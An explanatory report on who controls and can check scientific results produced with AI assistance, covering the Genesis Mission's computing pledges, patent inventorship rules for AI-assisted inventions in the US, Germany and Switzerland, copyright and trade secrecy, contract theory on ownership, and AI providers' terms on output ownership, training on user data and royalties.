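# Who controls and who can check research results produced with AI

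## How AI assistance enters research, and what has to be decided

AI companies, chip makers and governments now supply scientists and engineers with computing time, access to AI models, and software agents that write proofs, propose designs and analyse experiments. On 8 October 2026, eleven technology companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission, a US government effort to speed up scientific research with AI. The chip maker Nvidia pledged $1 billion, its competitor AMD $500 million, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, $200 million. Anthropic and Google pledged $150 million each, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*. Emerald AI and AMP pledged $100 million each, and Micron, Crusoe, Armada and Amazon Web Services pledged $50 million each.

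The companies promised access to computing and software, not cash. The White House fact sheet did not state when they will deliver it, over how long, how the agencies will divide it or how the dollar values were calculated, as The Vanguard USA noted in *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms*. Some of the companies have since given details of their own contributions. NVIDIA (2026) will provide its $1 billion over five years, a figure that includes support for universities, quantum computing and cloud firms that serve the government. Amazon Web Services will give up to $50 million in credits over three years to projects selected from proposals by agencies and their research partners.

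The face value of such help is only a rough guide to what it costs the giver. OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026), published in July, offered Genesis researchers up to $10 million of model use for $2.5 million spent. Credits also don't reserve computing capacity. The Straits Times, in *Trump secures US$2.4 billion AI pledge*, said it was unclear how the companies would set capacity aside for scientists while other customers pay high prices. The October total probably overlaps with older promises, because the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) had already counted more than $800 million in partner commitments in July, and FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* later put the combined sum from industry at only $2.5 billion.

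The credits pay for calculations, and several parties may have a say over the results. Following a single research question is the easiest way to see how many decisions this involves.

### One question from start to finish

OpenAI has committed $3 million of model use to two research campaigns for the Genesis Mission. It intends one of them to search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures and at practical pressures. Superconductors carry electric current without loss, but the known ones need deep cold or enormous pressure.

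Several bodies helped choose that question. The White House sets national challenges for the mission and announced new ones in July in *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The Department of Energy, which leads the mission, selects research teams. OpenAI then directed its credits to superconductors, though those teams might have preferred to spend them on another problem. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that researchers must remain at the centre, "defining the questions, choosing the methods, challenging the outputs, and validating the results". That is hard to reconcile with a campaign that the company itself named, unless scientists at the laboratories proposed the topic, and OpenAI did not state whether they had.

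OpenAI would supply the model, but the model might run on another organization's machine. Researchers can use OpenAI's models over the internet, on servers the company controls. OpenAI has also installed reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for the National Nuclear Security Administration's laboratories to share. The location matters because whoever runs the machine can normally keep the record of what the researchers asked and what the model answered.

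Scientists at laboratories and universities would then query the model, simulate the compounds it proposes, and make samples of the promising ones. Besides the name of a material, this work would produce simulation data, code, recipes for the samples, logs of the exchanges with the model, and a long list of compounds that failed. That list could be very useful to the next person who trains a model on superconductors.

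OpenAI did not say in its announcement who would see all this first. By default, the laboratory team does, and so does OpenAI if the exchanges pass through its servers. To check a promising candidate, somebody outside the team has to make the material and measure its resistance, and they need the team's recipe to start. Whether a magnet manufacturer may then use the material depends on patents and on contracts the parties signed before anyone knew what they would find.

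### Provider, commissioner and programme

In this report, the *provider* owns or runs the AI system and makes it available. The *commissioner* decides what the system is built for or what it works on. The *programme* is the scientific or engineering effort that receives help. *Computational assistance* is any form of that help, whether computing time, model access, agents or credits. An *output* is anything the work produces, from a proof to a log file.

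One organisation often fills several of these roles. In the superconductor campaign, OpenAI is the provider and, to the extent that it picked the topic, also a commissioner. In the wider mission, the Department of Energy fills all three roles. It is the commissioner of the "closed-loop" AI experimentation platform that President Trump's executive order of November 2025 directs it to create, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). Roughly, "closed-loop" means that an AI system proposes experiments, instruments carry them out, and the data feed the next proposal. The department is also the provider of the American Science Cloud, a shared platform of models, data and supercomputers open to 342 organisations, according to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research*. Its national laboratories lead 87 of the 278 projects it has selected, by GovCon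 Wire's count, so it is part of the programme too.

Chip makers are harder to classify. Nvidia announced that it is working with Oracle and the department to build Solstice, a supercomputer with 100,000 Nvidia processors, at Argonne National Laboratory (NVIDIA, 2025). Once Argonne runs the machine, the laboratory is the provider for the scientists who use it, and Nvidia is only an equipment supplier. But Nvidia also collaborates on Genesis projects in fusion, quantum computing, accelerator design and microelectronics, and in those it is part of the programme.

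Lists of project leaders understate how often companies take part. Universities lead 168 of the 278 projects and companies only 19, but companies outnumber every other kind of organisation among team members, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. The department also required large-team applications to include a private partner. A call that broad leaves fewer specialists who are not involved. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, noticed that the department had openly advertised for people to judge the applications. He thought the likely reason was that nearly everyone who would normally do so had applied. He was writing about the choice of projects, but the same specialists are the obvious people to check the results later.

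Sometimes the same company commissions an AI system, provides it and uses it in its own research, so there is no contract between separate parties for an outsider to inspect. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery firm spun off from Google DeepMind, announced IsoDDE, a system that predicts, among other things, how proteins interact with potential drugs. Clinical Laboratory International reported that the company decided what to build, runs the system and uses it in its own drug programmes.

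### Four powers over a result

Control over a result is a bundle of powers, and it helps to take the bundle apart:

- the power to use the result, for instance to manufacture the material or run the code;
- the power to exclude others from using it, or to charge them for it;
- the power to disclose it or withhold it;
- the power to build on it, which includes training another AI model on it.

Different parties can hold different powers over the same result. If a university team found a new alloy using a company's model and a government grant, the university might own the patent and so decide who else may make the alloy. The funding agency might have a licence to use it for public purposes. An industrial partner might have the right to read the paper before publication and to delay it. The company that ran the model might keep the logs, including those of thousands of failed alloys, and train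 its next model on them. None of these parties would control the result outright. In a dispute, it would matter which power was at issue, since a university that has secured the patent may not have considered the logs.

A similar division could arise in one of the mission's health projects. The Department of Veterans Affairs plans to use Energy Department supercomputers to train models on medical records and genetic data so that they spot disease risks earlier, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission*. If the scientists published such a model's accuracy, every hospital could read the figure. But only those with the model's weights, the numbers set during training, could run the model or adapt it to another disease, and only those with access to the records could train a competing model on the same patients' data.

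Isomorphic Labs published results from its IsoDDE system but deliberately withheld most of the method. Its 27-page technical report, which the company described as a preview of a subset of the system's capabilities, contains benchmark results but little about the system's architecture or training. Scientific American reported that developers of open-source tools therefore have to guess how to achieve similar results. Competitors deciding where to invest can learn from the report that such predictions are possible, but they get almost nothing they would need to build on them. The company did not need a patent to keep that information from them, because it could simply leave the method undescribed.

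### Correct, asked for, understood

*Verification* means establishing that a result is what its producer claims, through a check that does not depend on trusting the producer. A company's own table of benchmark scores is evidence, sometimes good, but it does not count as verification until somebody else can repeat the measurement.

People who want a result checked may want to know whether it is correct, whether it is what the commissioner asked for, or whether anyone understands it. The answers can differ because each depends on something different. Correctness depends on logic or nature. Whether the result is what the commissioner asked for depends on the wording and purpose of the original question. Understanding depends on the readers, and it can grow over the years while the result stays the same.

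The superconductor campaign shows how the answers can differ. A model might correctly predict that some compound superconducts at room temperature under a pressure found only deep inside planets. The prediction would be true but wouldn't meet the campaign's goal, which is superconductivity at practical pressures. Or a material might pass every measurement in several laboratories while nobody could explain why it works. Physicists discovered superconductivity in 1911 and had no satisfactory theory of it until 1957. Conversely, a chemist can follow every step of a clear argument that a new compound will superconduct, make the sample, and find that it conducts like an ordinary metal.

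The same disagreement arose in mathematics in November 2026. Five physicists accepted an OpenAI proof about Yang–Mills theory, the equations behind most of particle physics, after examining a version that a computer can check. They wrote that "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page version in ordinary mathematical language, as Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported. The Columbia mathematician Peter Woit objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official statement of the prize problem expressly excludes this kind of proof. If he is right, the theorem may well be correct, but it is not the one the prize was for.

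How much each question matters depends on what people will do with the answer. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody has worked out, because trials have shown that the drugs help patients. A commissioner in a hurry may be content with evidence that a result works. Scientists who hope to extend the result usually also need to understand why it works, so they can see where it will stop working. The three checks also call for different checkers. A computer program can confirm that each line of a formal proof follows from the lines before it, but someone who knows the original problem has to judge whether the theorem is the one people wanted.

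### Why control limits checking

Whoever withholds an output, or the AI system that produced it, limits who can check it. Repeating a measurement requires the sample or the recipe, and checking a proof requires the proof. Finding out how often an AI system fails requires the system itself, or at least its full logs, because outsiders can't count the failures if the producer publishes only the successes.

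OpenAI announced its Yang–Mills result on 26 October and gave the proof only to the committee of five. Outsiders received the computer-checkable version about two weeks later and the written pages after about a month. Woit complained in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that nobody outside could challenge the company's claim in the meantime. The committee answered that it had a responsibility to check an important claim carefully before distributing it. That defence is weaker because OpenAI did not hold back its press release as well.

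A company that withholds the system itself limits checking for longer. Anyone can read the IsoDDE scores, but scientists outside the company cannot test whether IsoDDE does as well on proteins of their own choosing. Selective early access also limits checking, though to a lesser degree. Google DeepMind has an early-access programme for all 17 of the Energy Department's national laboratories, according to Google Cloud (2026), and OpenAI offers some models early to laboratory leaders it trusts. Scientists at these laboratories can test what the tools produce before scientists elsewhere can, so the companies choose who can check their tools first.

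## What gives a party control: patents, secrecy and incomplete contracts

A party that wants to keep others from using a research result can patent it, claim copyright in the text or code, keep it secret, or bind people by contract. Patents and copyright both require a human inventor or author, and universities and companies get their rights through that person, usually as the person's employer. If a machine made the invention, there may be no right for anyone to acquire.

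### An inventor has to be a person

American courts decide who invented something by asking who conceived it. Conception means that the inventor has formed, in their own mind, a "definite and permanent idea" of the whole working invention. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) restates this long-standing definition. The inventor must have a particular solution, not just a goal or a research plan, and it must be settled enough that someone with ordinary skill in the field could build it without extensive research.

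A physicist who asks a model for a superconductor that works at ordinary pressure has a goal but has not conceived an invention. If she has already chosen a compound and a way to make it, and uses the model to estimate its properties, she has conceived the invention. It is harder to say whether she conceived it if the model proposes the compound and she recognises that it is promising.

Making and testing a compound that an AI model proposed may not do much to qualify a chemist as an inventor. In *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr Laboratories* (1994), a leading case on conception, scientists at a drug company had the idea of treating HIV with the compound AZT, and government scientists ran the tests that showed it worked against the virus. The Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, held that the government scientists were not co-inventors on five of the six patents, because the company's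 idea was complete before they tested it. A chemist who only confirms a model's proposal has done roughly what the government scientists did.

The best-known ruling on AI and patents does not address this problem. In 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for US patents on two inventions, a food container with a fractal wall and a flashing emergency light. He named his AI system, DABUS, as the only inventor and said he had contributed nothing to the conception. The patent office did not dispute this. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual" and that an individual is a human being. The court said it was not deciding whether people may patent inventions they make with the help of AI. The ruling therefore blocks applicants who claim that no human conceived the invention, which few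 companies will do.

The patent office has addressed the more common situation and has changed its approach once. Its February 2024 guidance adopted the *Pannu* factors, which courts use to decide who counts as a joint inventor. Each person must contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or putting it into practice. The contribution must not be insignificant relative to the whole invention, and it must do more than explain what the field already knows. Even a lone researcher using an AI system had to pass this test, according to the 2024 text quoted in Mondaq's *The Human Element*.

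In November 2025 the USPTO withdrew that guidance entirely. It reasoned that an AI system is not a person, so a researcher working alone with one has no joint inventor. The office now treats AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment or research databases, even when they generate ideas. If one person used the system, the office asks only whether that person conceived the invention. The *Pannu* factors still apply when several people may be joint inventors.

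The new guidance is probably a relaxation at the patent office, which presumes that the people an applicant names are the real inventors and tells examiners to reject claims if the application lists an AI system. But the written standard may have become harder for a lone researcher to meet. In 2024 a significant contribution was enough. Now the researcher must have known every element of the claimed invention, and the office did not explain how far she may get that knowledge by reading the model's answer. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *AI And Inventorship In The U.S* (2026), advises businesses not to assume that someone who gives an AI tool a broad objective and adopts its solution is an inventor. In the firm's view, neither prompting nor accepting an output is enough by itself to settle who is an inventor. Courts will have to decide that question, since the office's guidance does not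 bind them.

### Germany, Switzerland and the provider's engineers

German judges have set a lower bar. In *DABUS* (2024), which also concerned an application by Thaler, the Federal Court of Justice agreed that only a natural person can be an inventor, but held that a human contribution is sufficient if it significantly influenced the overall success, even if an AI system made the main contribution. It let Thaler name himself as the inventor who had prompted DABUS to generate the container. The Swiss Federal Administrative Court reached a similar result. According to its *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025), a person can be the inventor if they contribute substantially to the AI process, recognise the outcome as a patentable invention and apply for protection.

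German judges accepted a man as the inventor of a container he says he did not invent. They reasoned that being an inventor is a legal status as well as a fact about who had an idea, and that no known system searched for technical solutions without any human preparation or influence.

The more important gap for control is that neither court had to say which act made Thaler the inventor, because he had built DABUS, trained it, run it and picked out the result. In most research with AI, different people do these things. OpenAI's engineers train a model, and a chemist at a national laboratory directs it and notices the useful compound. The German court expressly left open whether making or owning the system would be enough, or whether the inventor must have been more directly involved in the particular invention, for instance by starting the search or selecting among the results. According to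 Lenz & Staehelin's *AI Cannot Be an Inventor*, the Swiss court relied on Thaler having trained the system and supplied data as well as recognised the output. A provider could try to base a claim on its engineers' training of the model. That claim would be weak if they trained a general model without this invention in mind, and stronger if they adapted the model to the project.

In the United States, an engineer who only built a general tool would be unlikely to count as an inventor, but one who joins the research team and suggests the family of compounds that works might well be a joint inventor. That would matter a great deal because, under the US patent statute, each co-owner may use the patent without the others' consent and without sharing the proceeds, unless they have agreed otherwise.

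### When the names are wrong

A court can invalidate a patent that names the wrong inventors, even years after it was granted. In April 2026 the Federal Circuit struck down patents belonging to Fortress Iron, a maker of fences and railings, because the company had left out a Chinese co-inventor, as Bloomberg Law's *Inventorship Issue Dooms Railing Patents at Federal Circuit* (2026) reported. The company wanted to add him, but nobody could find him to give him the notice and hearing that the law requires for everyone concerned.

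Mondaq's *Who Invented That?* draws a warning for research with AI from Fortress Iron's case. Suppose a patent names two scientists, and in a lawsuit the other side obtains documents showing that an AI system conceived the whole invention. The owner could not correct the list of inventors, because there would be no human to add. The parallel isn't exact, because Fortress Iron had omitted a person whom the law recognises as an inventor, and an AI system is not one. A challenger would therefore have to prove that the named scientists did not conceive the invention. If the challenger proved that, the owner, like Fortress Iron, would have no way to correct the patent.

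Most of the proof would be in the logs, which show whether the idea came first from the scientists or from the model. A provider that keeps the logs may hold the evidence that determines whether its customer's patent is valid, even if the provider has no claim to the patent.

### Text, code and theorems

Copyright raises the same difficulty for written work. US courts have refused to let Thaler register a picture that he credited to another of his systems, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in March 2026. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) pointed out that this leaves the refusal in place but does not stop the Court from taking up the question in another case.

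The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) that copyright can cover AI output only where a human author has determined enough of its expressive elements. It does not think prompts alone give users of current tools enough control. According to Publishers Weekly's summary, *New Government Report Addresses Copyrightability of AI Works*, a person can still own their creative selection, arrangement or modification of the output. A scientist may therefore own no copyright in an AI-written analysis script they run unchanged, but would own at least the changes if they substantially rewrote it.

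On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its coding agent, Claude Code, which ran to 512,000 lines according to *The Claude Source Code Leak* (The Innovation Attorney, 2026). Anthropic sent copyright notices that removed more than 8,000 copies from the code-sharing site GitHub, as Freire reported in *AI Code Leak Exposes the Fault Lines of Copyright*. But Claude had reportedly written about 90 percent of the code, according to heise online's *Claude Code Leak*, so it is doubtful how much of it Anthropic could claim copyright in. The removals don't settle this, because a website can take material down after a notice, before any court has decided whether a copyright exists.

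Mathematicians can own even less of their work. US law excludes laws of nature and abstract ideas, including theorems, from patents because a patent on a formula would let its owner charge for every use of it, including uses nobody has thought of yet. In *Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972), the Supreme Court refused a patent on a method for converting numbers from one binary notation to another because it would in practice have been a patent on the algorithm. An engineer may patent a particular machine that relies on a theorem, but others can still use the theorem. Copyright covers only the wording of a proof, and perhaps not even that if a model wrote it. OpenAI could hold back its Yang–Mills proof for about a month, but once it released the proof, it could not stop anyone from using the theorem.

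### Secrecy instead of a patent

Unlike patent law, trade-secret law does not require a human inventor. In the United States, information qualifies as a trade secret if it has economic value because others do not know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A furnace schedule that a model devised on its own can meet those conditions as easily as one that an engineer devised. So if no human conceived an invention, secrecy may be the only legal way to profit from excluding others.

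Secrecy makes a result harder to check than a patent does. A patent applicant must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it, and the patent office normally publishes the application after 18 months, so an outsider can at least try to reproduce the invention. The owner of a trade secret has a reason to withhold that information, because disclosure destroys the right. Anyone the owner allows to check the work will probably have to sign a confidentiality agreement first, and may be unable to publish what they find.

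Patents can also hinder checking. In *Madey v. Duke University* (2002), the Federal Circuit read the exception for experiments so narrowly that ordinary university research can infringe a patent. Secrecy doesn't suit every invention, because it offers no protection against a competitor who discovers the same thing independently or takes the product apart. A company can hide a catalyst that it uses only in its own plant, but it can hardly hide the structure of a drug that it sells. Drug companies therefore have strong reasons to make sure a human can claim the invention.

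It is also unclear whether doubts about inventorship are already pushing firms from patents to secrecy. Isomorphic Labs kept the method behind IsoDDE secret, but companies kept their methods secret long before AI systems could invent anything. Thaler argued in his US case that patents for AI inventions would encourage disclosure, and the Federal Circuit dismissed the argument as speculative. His prediction is plausible, but nobody has yet quantified the effect.

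### Why someone usually qualifies

The gloomy argument applies only if no human conceived the invention, which may be rare. People choose the problem, prepare the data, reject most of what the model proposes and adjust the rest. Companies already patent discoveries they made with AI and list their scientists as the inventors, according to R&D World's *When AI does the inventing, the patent system doesn't want to know*. MIT researchers found the antibiotic halicin in 2020 by using a neural network to screen more than 100 million compounds, and the resulting patents name human scientists.

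In a harder example, the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory. Over six months, the model designed and ran more than 36,000 experiments on making proteins and brought the cost 40 percent below the previous benchmark. Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty told R&D World that people improved the quality of the reagents and decided when to give the model a recent preprint. But the model had proposed the central change of reagent before they gave it the preprint.

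Shetty's colleagues would have a reasonable claim to be inventors under the German test. Their claim is doubtful under the American test, unless one of them had the winning recipe in mind before the model proposed it or did enough to shape it. A patent application might have failed on novelty anyway, because the Stanford laboratory behind the old benchmark considered the recipe broadly similar to its own. Nobody filed for a patent, and the partners published a preprint, so doubt about inventorship did not lead to secrecy in the one example here where human conception looks weakest.

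Firms can also improve their chances by having a scientist modify what the model proposes and then claiming the modified version. Human testing and modification strengthen the case for inventorship, while prompting alone is usually insufficient, according to Mondaq's *AI And Patentability*. After the AZT case, modification looks safer than testing alone. However, the resulting patent is narrower, since a competitor may be free to use the model's original proposal.

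On balance, the counterargument is right about most research done with AI today. It is weakest for agents that receive a broad goal and return a finished design. The German court's remark that no system works without human influence dates from 2024, and it will not help much in an American court, where a human must have conceived the invention and influence alone is not enough.

### What the contract leaves out

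Patent and copyright law determines who starts with which rights, and the parties then trade those rights by contract. But no contract can cover every result of a research project, because the parties don't know the results when they sign it. An agreement might assign all "inventions" to a university but leave out the failed compounds, the logs or a model that the team adapted during the project.

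*Residual control rights* are the rights to decide whatever a contract does not settle. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), defined owning an asset as holding these rights. When something comes up that the contract does not cover, the parties bargain, and the owner has the stronger position because it can refuse access to the asset. Both parties foresee this at the start, so the party without the asset works or invests less because it expects to lose part of what its work will earn.

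Grossman and Hart applied the idea to insurance, where either the agent or the insurance company may own the list of clients. An agent who owns the list can take the clients to another insurer, and so has more reason to look for clients who will stay for years than an agent whose company owns it. Records of work with an AI model resemble the client list, because a laboratory that can take its logs and data to another provider has more reason to build them up carefully.

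Hart and John Moore extended the theory to many people and many assets in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990). They showed that two assets that are useless apart should have one owner, because otherwise each owner can hold up the other. A laboratory that adapts a provider's model to its own data can easily be held up in this way. The contract may give it the adapted weights, but if these work only on top of the provider's base model, the provider can make them worthless by withdrawing that model. With data and software, whoever runs the server often has the residual control in practice, even if the parties believed they had agreed otherwise.

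### Who should own an innovation

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole applied this reasoning to research in *The Management of Innovation* (1994). Their model has a research unit, which makes the discovery, and a customer, which can finance the work and use the result. When a provider supplies computational assistance, the researcher corresponds to the research unit and the provider to the customer.

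In one economic model of a researcher working with a customer, nobody can describe the innovation in advance, so a contract can assign ownership of it but cannot require anyone to deliver it. The contract also cannot enforce effort, because no court could observe how hard or how cleverly someone worked. The researcher is assumed to have no cash. If the researcher owns the innovation, the two sides bargain over a licence once it exists and split its value equally. If the customer owns it, the customer uses it and pays nothing more.

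In this example with invented numbers, a success is worth 100. The chance of success is 0.4 without special effort by the researcher and 0.6 with it. The effort takes time the researcher values at 8, and it is worth making because it adds 20 to the expected value.

If the researcher owns the result, she gets 50 from a success. Effort raises her expected income by 0.2 × 50 = 10, which is more than 8, so she makes the effort. If the provider owns the result, she gets nothing either way, so she doesn't make the effort.

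| Illustrative example | Researcher owns | Provider owns |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Provider expects | 0.6 × 50 = 30 | 0.4 × 100 = 40 |
| Researcher expects, after costs | 0.6 × 50 − 8 = 22 | 0 |
| Total | 52 | 40 |

Ownership by the researcher would create 12 more in total but leave the provider 10 worse off. A researcher with money would pay the provider something over 10 for the title, and both would gain. This researcher has no money, so a provider that can dictate terms keeps the title, and the extra 12 is never created.

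She might instead offer a share of the proceeds, like the royalties OpenAI has proposed. Suppose a court would enforce that promise. She can give up at most 10 of her 50, because the effort would not be worthwhile if she gained less than 40 from a success (0.2 × 40 = 8). The provider would then expect 0.6 × 60 = 36, still less than 40. To close the deal, she would have to add 4 in cash at the start. A grant of 4 at that point could therefore make possible a gain three times its size.

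Some evidence suggests that this also happens in practice. *The Control of Technology Alliances* (Josh Lerner and Robert Merges, 1998) examined 200 biotechnology alliances and found that research firms with more money kept more of the control rights. *Do Equity Financing Cycles Matter?* (Lerner, Hilary Shane and Alexander Tsai, 2003) found that small biotechnology firms gave up more control when they could not easily raise money elsewhere, and that those alliances were less successful. Deals made when money is hard to raise may differ in other ways too, but the pattern matches Aghion and Tirole's theory.

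### How strong is an AI provider's position?

Researchers using AI can often choose between providers, unlike the researcher in the example, whose only provider can dictate terms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all supply models to the Genesis Mission, whose patent clauses also limit what a supplier can demand. Suppose two providers offer equally good models and the computing costs each of them 10. If the researcher is the owner, a provider still expects 30 − 10 = 20, which is better than losing the project to its competitor. So neither provider can insist on the title, and the researcher gets it without paying.

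The equal split is questionable as well. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the researcher has to bargain with the customer because the customer uses the innovation. A magnet manufacturer would have far more use for a new superconductor than OpenAI would. If the manufacturer offers the researcher 80 for it, she has no reason to accept 50 from her AI provider. The provider keeps strong bargaining power only if the result needs its AI model to work, or if it competes in the same business, as Isomorphic Labs does in drugs.

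Researchers may also be able to withhold something the provider lacks, such as a hospital group's rare patient records or a laboratory's thirty years of measurements on one class of alloys. Suppose the chance of success in the example is only 0.2 without the researcher's full cooperation. The provider would then expect 20 from owning the result and 30 from letting the researcher own it, so it would voluntarily offer her ownership. With these numbers, it would do so whenever the chance of success without her full cooperation is below 0.3.

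Cheap substitutes have a similar effect. If a researcher can run a model whose weights anyone may download, she needs no provider's permission and can pay for the computing out of an ordinary grant. The model only has to be good enough that she can credibly refuse a bad contract, even if better models are available.

Other changes would favour the provider. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the customer can also invest in the project, and it should own the result if its investment matters more than the researcher's effort. A provider that builds a special model for one research question could fairly make that argument. More autonomous systems would also favour the provider. In the example, effort is worthwhile overall if it raises the chance of success by more than 8 percentage points, but a researcher who keeps only half the value won't make the effort unless it adds more than 16. If agents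 improve until human effort adds only 5 points, the economic case for giving the researcher title disappears, at about the same time as her claim to have conceived the invention.

Neither side in the model gains from letting outsiders check the result. A researcher who owns a valuable recipe may guard it as closely as a provider would, and the total of 52 does not include what other scientists lose if they cannot test it. A funder who wants independent checks therefore has to secure access to the recipe, data and logs in the original contract, because the holder of the residual rights can refuse it later.

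## Private suppliers: ownership clauses, royalties and researchers' unpublished work

Most researchers accept an AI company's standard terms without negotiating when they open an account. The large providers' terms let customers keep the output, so a chemist who gets a new alloy from a model does not owe the provider a share of it. But the provider may keep a record of her ideas and, on some accounts, train its next model on them.

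### Who owns the output

Under OpenAI's *Business terms*, customers keep their rights in whatever they enter and own all the output. OpenAI also transfers to them its own "right, title, and interest, if any", but there may be no patent right to transfer if no human conceived the invention. OpenAI's *Education terms* contain nearly the same clause for teachers.

The clause settles ownership only between the customer and OpenAI. A university can still claim its employee's invention. Another customer who asks a similar question may receive much the same answer and own that too.

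Anthropic and Google had similar terms in late 2025. All three companies gave business customers better privacy terms than individuals and forbade customers to build competing models.

| | Output | Training on business accounts | Training on personal or free accounts | Competing models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2026) | Customer owns it | Not by default | Yes, unless the user opts out | Forbidden, with narrow exceptions |
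| Anthropic (late 2025) | Customer owns it, if they comply with the terms | No | Yes, if the user leaves the setting on | Forbidden |
| Google, for Gemini (late 2025) | Google claims no ownership | Not on paid developer services | Yes on the free developer service; in the app, unless the user turns it off | Forbidden |

OpenAI's Services Agreement forbids customers to use output, even though they own it, "to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services", apart from permitted exceptions. One exception lets customers use output to adjust models that OpenAI offers for that purpose.

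A laboratory might have a model describe 50,000 microscope images, then train a small program on the descriptions to recognise flaws in crystals. That program probably doesn't compete with anything OpenAI sells today. If OpenAI later sold a product for materials research, the program could fall under the ban even though the laboratory had done nothing new. The ban therefore gets wider as a provider moves into science. It binds only customers, so it doesn't apply to a non-customer who finds the descriptions in a published dataset.

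Companies may worry more about other people's rights than about OpenAI's. Under its *Service terms* (2026), OpenAI covers API customers, who connect their own software to its models, against claims that the output infringes someone's intellectual property. The exceptions include cases where the customer knew or should have known about the infringement, so a drug company that skipped its usual patent search could hardly count on being covered.

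### Training on what researchers enter

OpenAI may train on what people enter into personal ChatGPT and Codex accounts unless they opt out, but it excludes business products and the API by default (Popular AI, *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, 2026). Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, which mathematicians also use to draft and check proofs. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, confirmed that the company uses de-identified data to improve ChatGPT and Codex, and said that every company with a large language model does the same (*your data never left your computer*, 2026). That claim is too broad if he meant to include business accounts, because providers promise otherwise for those.

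One careless member can expose a whole research team's unpublished work. If three co-authors use a university's business account and the fourth pastes the shared draft into a personal one, the provider may train on the draft, and the other three would probably never find out.

Feedback can also let a supplier use researchers' unpublished work. OpenAI's consumer terms, in force since January 2026, let the company use feedback without restriction or payment. OpenAI has also told users that if they rate an answer, it may train on the whole conversation, even if they have opted out of training. A physicist who clicks "thumbs down" because the model got her unpublished argument wrong may therefore be letting OpenAI train on that argument.

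A provider that promises not to train on users' data may still store it. OpenAI has usually stored API logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Google has warned users of its free developer service not to enter confidential information, because human reviewers may read it.

### A share of the discovery

OpenAI has considered taking a share of the value some customers create with its AI, in addition to charging a fee. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) that as AI moves into fields such as drug discovery and energy, "licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing will share in the value created". At Davos she gave the example of taking a "license to the drug that is discovered" with OpenAI's technology, according to The Information, which understood her to mean a share of the profits.

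A royalty would give OpenAI a share of the profits but leave the drug company in control of the drug. A licence might also let OpenAI make the drug or authorise others to do so, depending on its terms.

Some readers took Friar's post to mean that OpenAI would claim part of any user's discovery. Kevin Weil, who works on science at OpenAI, replied that she meant large organisations that had shown interest in such partnerships. It was "not something we're doing today", he wrote, and any future deal would be a separate agreement with a company and would not affect individual users. The Decoder reported his reply in *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*. The standard terms support his reply, since they already give the output to the customer.

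Royalties and fees differ mainly in who loses money when a project fails. Suppose a small biotech firm needs a year of heavy model use, which costs the provider $3 million to supply. The project has a 5 percent chance of producing a drug with total sales of $2 billion. The provider could charge $5 million now or 5 percent of sales later. The royalty would come to $100 million, but the firm would owe it only if the drug succeeded, so the average payment is also $5 million. If the project failed, the firm would lose $5 million under the fee, while the provider would lose $3 million under the royalty.

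| Illustrative example: provider's profit | Drug fails (95%) | Drug succeeds (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of $5 million | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Royalty of 5% | −$3 million | $97 million | $2 million |

With a royalty, the firm pays nothing if the drug fails, and the provider takes the loss, which a large provider can bear more easily than the firm can. If the provider made the same deal on 100 unrelated projects, three successes would cover its costs, and it would have only about a 12 percent chance of getting fewer than three. The biotech firm has one project and may have little cash, so it might well prefer the royalty.

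The delay before sales makes the royalty less attractive to the provider. If the sales came ten years later and the provider wanted a return of 10 percent a year, it would have to ask for about 13 percent of sales to match a $5 million fee today. The royalty would also tend to attract firms with doubtful projects, because firms that think highly of their own projects would rather pay the fee.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described the idea as a form of investment. He said scientific discovery with AI may need so much capital that OpenAI might think of itself as an investor in some cases, though it was not doing so yet. Albergotti (2026), in *Why OpenAI’s drug royalties proposal won’t work*, quoted that remark but thought the plan would fail. He compared it to giving Stephen King free word-processing software in exchange for a share of his next book. He argued that the cost and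 failure rate of clinical trials hold medicine back more than the difficulty of finding candidate drugs. Drugs designed with AI do better in the first, safety-focused phase of trials, he wrote, but are no more likely to win approval.

If Albergotti is right about trials, the fair royalty is small but not zero. Competition looks like the bigger obstacle to royalties. It weakens OpenAI's demand for them, just as it weakens a demand for ownership, unless the drug company is short of money or OpenAI offers something other suppliers don't.

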